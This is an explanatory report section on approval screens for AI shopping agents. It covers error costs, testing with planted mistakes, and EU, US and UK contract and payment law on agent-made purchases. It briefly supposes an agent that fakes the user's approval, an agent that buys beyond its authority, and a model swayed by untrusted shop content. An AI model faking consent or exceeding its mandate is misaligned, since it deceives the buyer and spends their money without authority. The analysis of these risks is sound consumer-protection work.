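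A wrong date on a non-refundable 200-euro flight could cost the whole fare. At a 2% error rate, mistakes would cost an average of 0.02 × 200, or 4 euros per flight. If interrupting the user costs 20 cents, a prompt would be worthwhile if the user caught more than 5% of the mistakes. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would save about 54 cents per flight.

| | Refundable jumper | Non-refundable flight |
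|---|---|---|
| When the user discovers a mistake | On trying it on | Perhaps at the airport |
| Cost of a missed mistake | €10 of time | €200 |
| Catch rate at which a prompt breaks even | 100% | 5% |
| Better check | After delivery | Before payment |

A cancellation window lets the user undo the flight booking, much as they could return the jumper, but only until the window closes. The user has to read the agent's message in time and, as with Amazon's auto-buy, the purchase stands unless they cancel. That default is reasonable for socks but poor for a 200-euro ticket.

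An agent can also give the buyer time to cancel by holding an order for an hour before sending it to the shop. This would work even with sellers that refuse cancellations, although the price could change or the item could sell out in the meantime.

### A cart screen for the running shoes

Suppose the user asked for road shoes in size 41 for at most 100 euros, the agent found only a trail shoe in size 40, and the shop offers free returns. The confirmation screen could list the following, from top to bottom.

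| Line | What the user sees | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Differences from the request | "Size 40, you asked for 41. Trail shoe, you asked for road." | Experiments on directing attention to one line. Choosing this line is a judgement. |
| Total | €94.95 with delivery, limit €100 | Judgement |
| Seller | The shop's name, and "first purchase here" | Judgement |
| Recurring charges | Nothing, unless there are some | Partly the pop-up experiments, in which people stopped reading a line that hadn't mattered |
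| Return terms | "Free returns within 30 days" | The cost comparison above |

The confirmation shows any difference between the request and the cart first, because the user already knows what they asked for and the rest of the cart mostly repeats it. Software can find a difference in size by comparing the request with the shop's data. AWS advises against letting a language model that has read untrusted content decide how risky an action is. The same caution applies to finding differences, because a model that misread the shop's page could miss them too.

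If the software detects the wrong size, the agent should first look for size 41 elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. The user should see the difference only if no exact match exists, or if the agent had to choose between, say, the right size and the right type of shoe.

When there is a difference, the approve button could stay inactive until the user swipes across that line. Otherwise, an ordinary button would do. People would then have to swipe only when there was a difference to check, which should help the swipe stay effective, though this too is a guess.

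The screen shouldn't display "matches your request" when the software finds no difference between the order and the request. Software can check a shoe's size and price but not whether the user will find it comfortable, and people might stop checking the order themselves if they see a green tick.

### Testing with planted mistakes

An agent provider can't tell from approval rates alone whether a confirmation design gets people to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many of them people catch. Anthropic's vendor did this with dangerous commands. For a shopping agent, a canary might be a cart with the wrong shoe size, which the system would never order even if the user approved it.

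A few hundred tests are enough to estimate the average catch rate across users. If that rate is about 14%, roughly 510 tests would measure it to within 3 percentage points. Showing that a new screen raises it from 14% to 20% would take about 610 tests per design. Measuring one person's catch rate would be impractical, because even ten tests would annoy them and still be too few for a reliable estimate.

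The main objection to planted mistakes is that they deceive customers. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also deceived their participants, by disguising their own website as someone else's. A university ethics board had approved the study, the researchers explained the deception afterwards, and fewer than 2% of participants objected. But they were doing paid research tasks, whereas shoppers expect their cart to be real. A shopper who refuses a planted order may also conclude that the agent is careless and stop using it.

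A provider could ask for volunteers, tell them that some orders will be tests, never charge for those orders, and reveal each test as soon as the user responds. Volunteers who expect tests will probably check more carefully, so the result would be closer to an upper limit than to the true rate. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that companies may reuse the data. A record of missed tests could hurt a customer who later disputes a charge, so the provider should store only averages.

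Returns give a rough measure of how many wrong orders users catch, without deceiving anyone. If users refused 12 wrong orders at the prompt and later returned 76 as the wrong item, the estimated catch rate would be 12 out of 88, or 13.6%. But people keep some wrong items. If they kept a third of the wrong items they approved, the true rate would be 12 out of 126, or 9.5%.

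## What does the law require before a buyer is bound?

Someone who approves the wrong shoes can try to get the money back from three companies. The shop must give a refund if the order never bound the buyer, or if the buyer has a right to return the goods. The bank must refund a payment that the buyer didn't authorise. The company behind the agent may owe compensation if it ran the agent carelessly. Tapping a confirmation screen can defeat the claim against the bank without affecting the right to return the shoes.

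Legislators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom wrote most of these rules for people who place their own orders. Courts have hardly applied them to AI agents, so much of what lawyers say about agents is argument rather than settled law.

### Europe's order button

Article 8(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, requires online shops to clearly show the product's main characteristics, the total price and the length of any continuing contract directly before the consumer orders. The shop must also ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges a duty to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the button may carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase.

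Article 8(2) releases the buyer only if the shop breaks the second duty, which is to make clear that ordering means paying. A shop that labels its button "Continue" can't hold the buyer to the order. If the shop labels the button correctly but hides the shoe size, the buyer needs another remedy, such as returning the shoes. The same is true if the buyer simply overlooks the size.

Germany applies the rule through section 312j of its Civil Code, under which no contract is formed unless the trader meets the labelling duty. *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, concerned a man who reserved four double rooms in a German hotel on Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking". He never arrived, and the hotel billed him 2,240 euros in cancellation fees. The Court held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the booking process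 is. It left a German court to decide whether people necessarily associate "booking" with a duty to pay, and the man owes the fees only if they do.

An agent's confirmation screen could fail the same test. A court would have to judge a button labelled "Approve" without considering the total of 94.95 euros printed above it, so "Pay 94.95 euros" would be a safer label. A prompt that asks only for a fingerprint may have no label at all, but the rule also covers functions similar to a button. The hotel's case depended on words that Booking.com had chosen, and a shop that sells through an agent provider's screen could likewise depend on the provider's wording.

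The Court of Justice of the EU's *Online orders* (2024) extended the rule to orders where the duty to pay depends on a later event. A tenant had used a website to hire Conny, a debt recovery firm that would try to reclaim excess rent and, if it succeeded, keep a third of the annual rent saved. The landlords argued that the tenant had never validly authorised Conny because its order button didn't mention payment. A consumer isn't bound by a badly labelled order but may still choose to confirm it.

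This is the closest ruling to a purchase by an absent user. Like the tenant, someone who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes if the price falls below 100 euros clicks once and owes money only if something happens later. By analogy, the screen that collects this instruction should mention the duty to pay. But the tenant dealt directly with the firm he would have to pay, whereas the agent may not have found a shop when the user gives the instruction.

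### Can an agent's click be the buyer's acknowledgement?

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay or whether a person still has to confirm. Busch, a law professor who advises the European Commission on consumer policy, wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE's project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but Busch presents the views as his own.

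The directive's wording favours requiring a person to acknowledge the duty to pay, because it says that "the consumer" must do so and defines a consumer as a natural person. In Fuhrmann-2, the Court also relied on a passage in the preamble saying that consumers should be able to tell when they take on that duty. An absent user who learns of the purchase from a notification finds out only after taking it on.

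On the other side, the directive places the duty on the shop. When an agent clicks a button labelled "Buy now" in a browser, the shop has labelled the button correctly and may be unable to tell that a program clicked it. The directive mostly leaves the formation and validity of contracts to national law, so a national court could attribute the agent's click to the user. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, a law firm's analysis of the British rules, compares the agent to a personal assistant or relative who buys something online with the consumer's card. The comparison has a weakness, though, because a human assistant who sees "order with obligation to pay" understands the warning and can go back to ask.

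A compromise would let users acknowledge the duty to pay when they delegate the task. The Conny judgment gives this some support, because one click in that case covered a payment that might never fall due. But the shop must also show the product and the total price directly before the order. A user who asked for "running shoes for at most 100 euros" has seen neither, while one who signed a mandate for a specific model and size at a specific shop has seen most of what the directive requires.

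If the stricter answer is right, shops carry the risk, because a buyer whose agent ordered without their involvement could wait to see whether the shoes fit before confirming or disowning the order. Buyers in Europe already have a right to return most goods, so the difference would matter mainly for purchases without that right, such as hotel rooms.

Ordering through a programming interface raises a further problem because there is no button. The labelling rule applies only when ordering involves a button or something similar, but the shop still has to obtain an explicit acknowledgement. Busch suggests writing such duties into the protocols that agents and shops use, an approach he calls "compliance by protocol". AP2's signed mandate could perhaps serve as the acknowledgement if the screen that collects it tells the user they will have to pay.

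Busch would also distinguish purchases that a person confirms from purchases that an agent completes alone. Confirmed purchases could keep fairly light disclosure rules. For the others, he proposes stricter design requirements and possibly "circuit-breakers", which would force the agent to ask again above a certain value or for certain products. The law would then require an approval threshold, and users could not switch it off.

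### Fourteen days to return the shoes

Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online buyer has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason. Approving the wrong size doesn't affect this right. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer normally pays the return postage. If the shop never mentions the right to withdraw, the buyer gets up to 12 more months.

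For the trail shoes at 94.95 euros, the buyer would therefore lose only the postage and some time. If the agent had chosen express delivery at 12 euros instead of standard delivery at 5.95, the shop could keep the 6.05 difference only if the consumer had "expressly opted" for the faster service. It is also unsettled whether a choice the agent made alone meets that condition.

A buyer's right under the directive to change their mind doesn't cover some of the most expensive mistakes. It excludes hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for a particular date, as well as personalised goods and food that spoils quickly. Most of the directive doesn't apply to passenger transport, although the order-button rule does. Someone whose agent books a flight for the wrong day can challenge whether the button met that rule, but has no right under the directive to change their mind.

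Busch notes that EU law recently added an online withdrawal function, which shops typically provide as a button. He asks whether shops should also have to offer a "withdrawal API", so that an agent could cancel an order as easily as it placed it.

### Status of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. A separate proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. Neither is law, and when they were published, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on them.

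The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would give consumers "clearer rights" when an AI agent buys for them, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. The Act would also address fake countdowns and false claims that a product has nearly sold out, which could rush people into approving a cart. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal would protect people well when they use agents, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

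In April 2025, members of the European Law Institute adopted non-binding model rules for AI assistants that make consumer contracts (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Busch, who helped draft them, says they combine design requirements for the agent with contractual rights for the user. Until the EU legislates, Article 8(2) and national contract law determine whether an agent's order is binding.

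### Subscriptions and electronic agents in the United States

US federal law has no general order-button rule and gives online buyers no general right to return goods. Its main consent rule, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, covers online sales in which the seller treats silence as agreement to further charges, as when a free trial becomes a paid subscription. The seller must disclose all material terms before collecting billing details, obtain the consumer's "express informed consent" before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

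ROSCA would apply to an order for running shoes if the shop added a delivery membership that was free for a month and then cost $10 a month, but not to the shoes alone. A user who is present can consent to the membership if the screen states the later charge clearly. An absent user who let the agent spend up to $100 on running shoes hasn't consented to it, even if the free first month keeps the order within the limit. The agent may have read the terms, but ROSCA requires the consumer's consent, so American lawyers face much the same question as European ones.

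In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ROSCA, adopted a broader rule that would have made cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court vacated the rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, but ROSCA stayed in force throughout. The court's objection was procedural, so the agency can try again, and in December 2025 it invited comments on a petition for a new rule.

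State law mostly determines whether the shoe order is a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. "Electronic agent" covers any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, including software much simpler than today's agents. Federal law also recognises contracts made this way if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

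Under Section 14, a program can make a contract, but a user can still object that they never authorised a particular purchase. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the law on human agents could help decide whether they did, though courts had yet to apply it to autonomous AI. Authority can be express, as when someone asks for two tickets to a particular concert at up to $400 each. It can also be implied, as when someone asks for their regular groceries every Sunday and leaves the details to the agent. An instruction to buy road shoes in size 41 wouldn't authorise trail shoes in size 40, but "get me some running shoes" might.

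Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's electronic agent, but it doesn't cover mistakes made by the buyer's own agent. For example, a shopper who types 11 pairs instead of 1 on an automated order page can avoid the order if the page offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them.

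A user whose own agent picks the wrong size didn't make an error with the shop's system, so this right doesn't apply. The outcome then depends on other law, including the ordinary law of mistake. The user might argue that the agent counts as somebody else's because it belongs to OpenAI or Meta. But section 10 covers cancelling an order with the party whose system the person used, and the shoe order went to the shop.

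Confirmation screens weaken even the claims that section 10 covers. UETA's official comments cite such a screen as an example of a chance to correct an error. A shopper who typed 11 by mistake and then approved a page listing 11 pairs would lose the right to undo the purchase, even if they hadn't read the page.

Section 10 also covers records that change in transmission. If the user and the shop had agreed to use a security procedure, such as AP2's comparison of the approved and current carts, and the shop skipped it, the user might be able to disown an altered order. The user would have to show that the check would have revealed the change.

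### Britain's guidance and Meta's new terms

Britain's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 contain a similar order-button rule. According to CMS, the rule binds the retailer, not the agent provider, but a provider could commit an unfair commercial practice if its agent's design stops retailers from complying. CMS advises providers to pass the retailer's information on to the consumer, ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, and make clear that it costs money.

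CMS also considers a user who asks for a blue XL t-shirt from any shop, for between £30 and £40, and never sees the agent's choice. CMS thinks the rule arguably makes little sense in that case. If the agent acts personally for the consumer, the retailer may only need to give the required information to the agent. That would suit agent providers, but the user would have only the agent's reading of the product page.

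Under English contract law, an AI system can't be a party to a sale. According to Pinsent Masons, the contract binds the user only if the agent acts within its actual or apparent authority. A user who taps to approve a cart containing trail shoes has given actual authority for that purchase. A user who asked for size 41 and was absent when the agent bought another size has not, but the shop could argue apparent authority if the user's signed permission covered running shoes up to a set price and didn't specify a size.

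The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, issued guidance on AI agents in March 2026. Media Drum World, citing a summary by the consumer group Which?, reports that a retailer is responsible for its own AI agent even if another company built it. This would help a buyer who chose the trail shoes because the shop's chatbot said they suited pavements, but it doesn't directly settle who is responsible when the buyer's own assistant makes the mistake.

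The CMA also made Meta change its UK terms for Muse, which now require the company to use "reasonable skill and care". The same terms warn that Muse may produce inaccurate output or fail to complete actions as intended. Ordering size 40 after a clear request for 41 looks careless, but Meta could reply that the user saw the size and approved it. The user would have a stronger claim if Muse's summary had shown 41. CMS thinks that such a misstatement could be a misleading commercial practice, and that a provider couldn't enforce a term excluding all its liability.

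Which? says nobody yet knows whether card protection, under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 or through chargeback, will cover purchases made through an AI platform. Section 75 lets a buyer claim against the credit card company for the seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation, but only on items costing between £100 and £30,000, so a £94.95 pair of shoes would fall below the minimum. A more expensive pair would qualify by price, but a shop that sends exactly what the agent ordered hasn't broken its contract.

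The table applies the contract rules to the trail shoes in size 40, when the user had asked for road shoes in size 41.

| | User present and taps to approve | User absent, agent orders alone |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Bound if the button makes the duty to pay clear. Can withdraw within 14 days of delivery. | Unclear whether the agent's click binds the user. Can withdraw within 14 days of delivery. |
| US | Bound in most cases. Returns depend on the shop's policy. | A contract can form without review, but the user can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. |
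| UK | Bound if the button makes the duty to pay clear. Can cancel within 14 days of delivery. | Depends on the agent's authority, and the button rule is hard to apply. Can cancel within 14 days of delivery. |

### When is an approved payment unauthorised?

Contract law governs the order, but the payment has its own rules. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive and similar British regulations, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank must prove it was properly authenticated, and a record that someone used the card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

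That consent covers the amount and the payee but not product details such as shoe size, so a user who approves the wrong cart has usually authorised the payment. For some mistakes, it is less clear whether they have.

| What happened | Is the payment authorised in Europe? |
|---|---|
| The screen showed size 40 and the user approved it | Yes |
| The screen said size 41 but the cart held size 40, with the right shop and total | Probably, but the user may have a claim against whoever supplied the false description |
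| The user approved 94.95 euros and the shop charged 120 | No, because the user didn't agree to that amount |
| The agent faked the user's approval | No, but the bank's records may suggest otherwise |
| An absent user allowed up to 100 euros for running shoes and the agent bought size 40 | Probably |
| An absent user allowed only size 41 and the agent bought size 40 | Disputed, because the bank may have checked only the amount and the shop |

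European law gives users who are absent at the time of purchase one extra protection. A buyer can reclaim an authorised card payment within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending. A user who pre-approved regular coffee orders might use this rule to reclaim a charge of 560 euros. The rule wouldn't cover the shoes, because 94.95 euros is about what the user expected to pay.

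American law defines unauthorised payments differently for credit and debit cards. A credit card charge is unauthorised if someone without actual, implied or apparent authority made it and the cardholder received no benefit. A buyer who keeps the goods has received a benefit. A debit card transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the consumer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. These rules refer to a "person", and it's unclear how they apply to a program that received a payment token from a wallet. If the debit card rule does cover such programs, a user who connected a debit card to an agent may struggle to claim the legal cap on losses.

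JD Supra's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* describes an agent that buys a more expensive product after misunderstanding the user. The user may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant treat it as a valid purchase by the user's agent. Visa expects to handle such disputes with its usual questions about whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Its chief product officer, Jack Forestell, acknowledged a harder case, in which the consumer and the merchant both did their part but "something happened in the middle" (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*). He said Visa was changing how it captures data to prevent such problems.

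The trail shoe purchase went wrong in that middle area. Busch observes that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent provider and the seller should share such losses.

### What a habitual tap can cost

An approval counts as consent even if the buyer gave it carelessly, and buyers tend to approve more carelessly as they see more prompts. A prompt that prevents few mistakes can therefore leave the buyer worse off if it also weakens their claim over the mistakes that remain.

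Let L₁ be the buyer's average loss from a wrong order they approved, L₀ the average loss from a wrong order the agent placed without asking, and d the catch rate. The prompt reduces the buyer's losses only if

(1 − d) × L₁ < L₀

which means that d must exceed 1 − L₀ / L₁.

Suppose an agent books a non-refundable 200-euro flight for the wrong day. If the agent didn't ask first, the buyer might win a refund in 3 disputes out of 10, for an average loss of 140 euros. Assume that a buyer who approved the booking would always lose the full 200 euros. Asking then reduces the average loss only if more than 30% of buyers catch the error when prompted. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the average loss with a prompt is 172.80 euros, which is 32.80 euros more than without one.

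The refund rate in this example is invented, and nobody has published dispute outcomes that could supply a real one. The result also reverses for goods the buyer can return. If returning the shoes takes 6 euros in postage and time worth 10 euros, a European buyer loses 16 euros whether or not they approved the order. Each mistake the prompt catches therefore saves the buyer 16 euros, not counting the inconvenience of the interruption.

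An agent provider could remove the disadvantage by promising that an approval won't count against the buyer when the cart contradicts the recorded request. The provider would then pay for mistakes such as ordering size 40 instead of 41, which software could have found without the user's help. Link already offers something similar through free returns on eligible purchases.

Visa expects most agents to ask for approval at first. Forestell imagined an agent asking a user who has approved a thousand purchases, "Do you want me to just not check?" A user who says yes moves from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. In a later dispute, the bank would have a record of that one answer but no approval of the order itself, and the outcome would depend on how precisely the user's permission described what the agent could buy.
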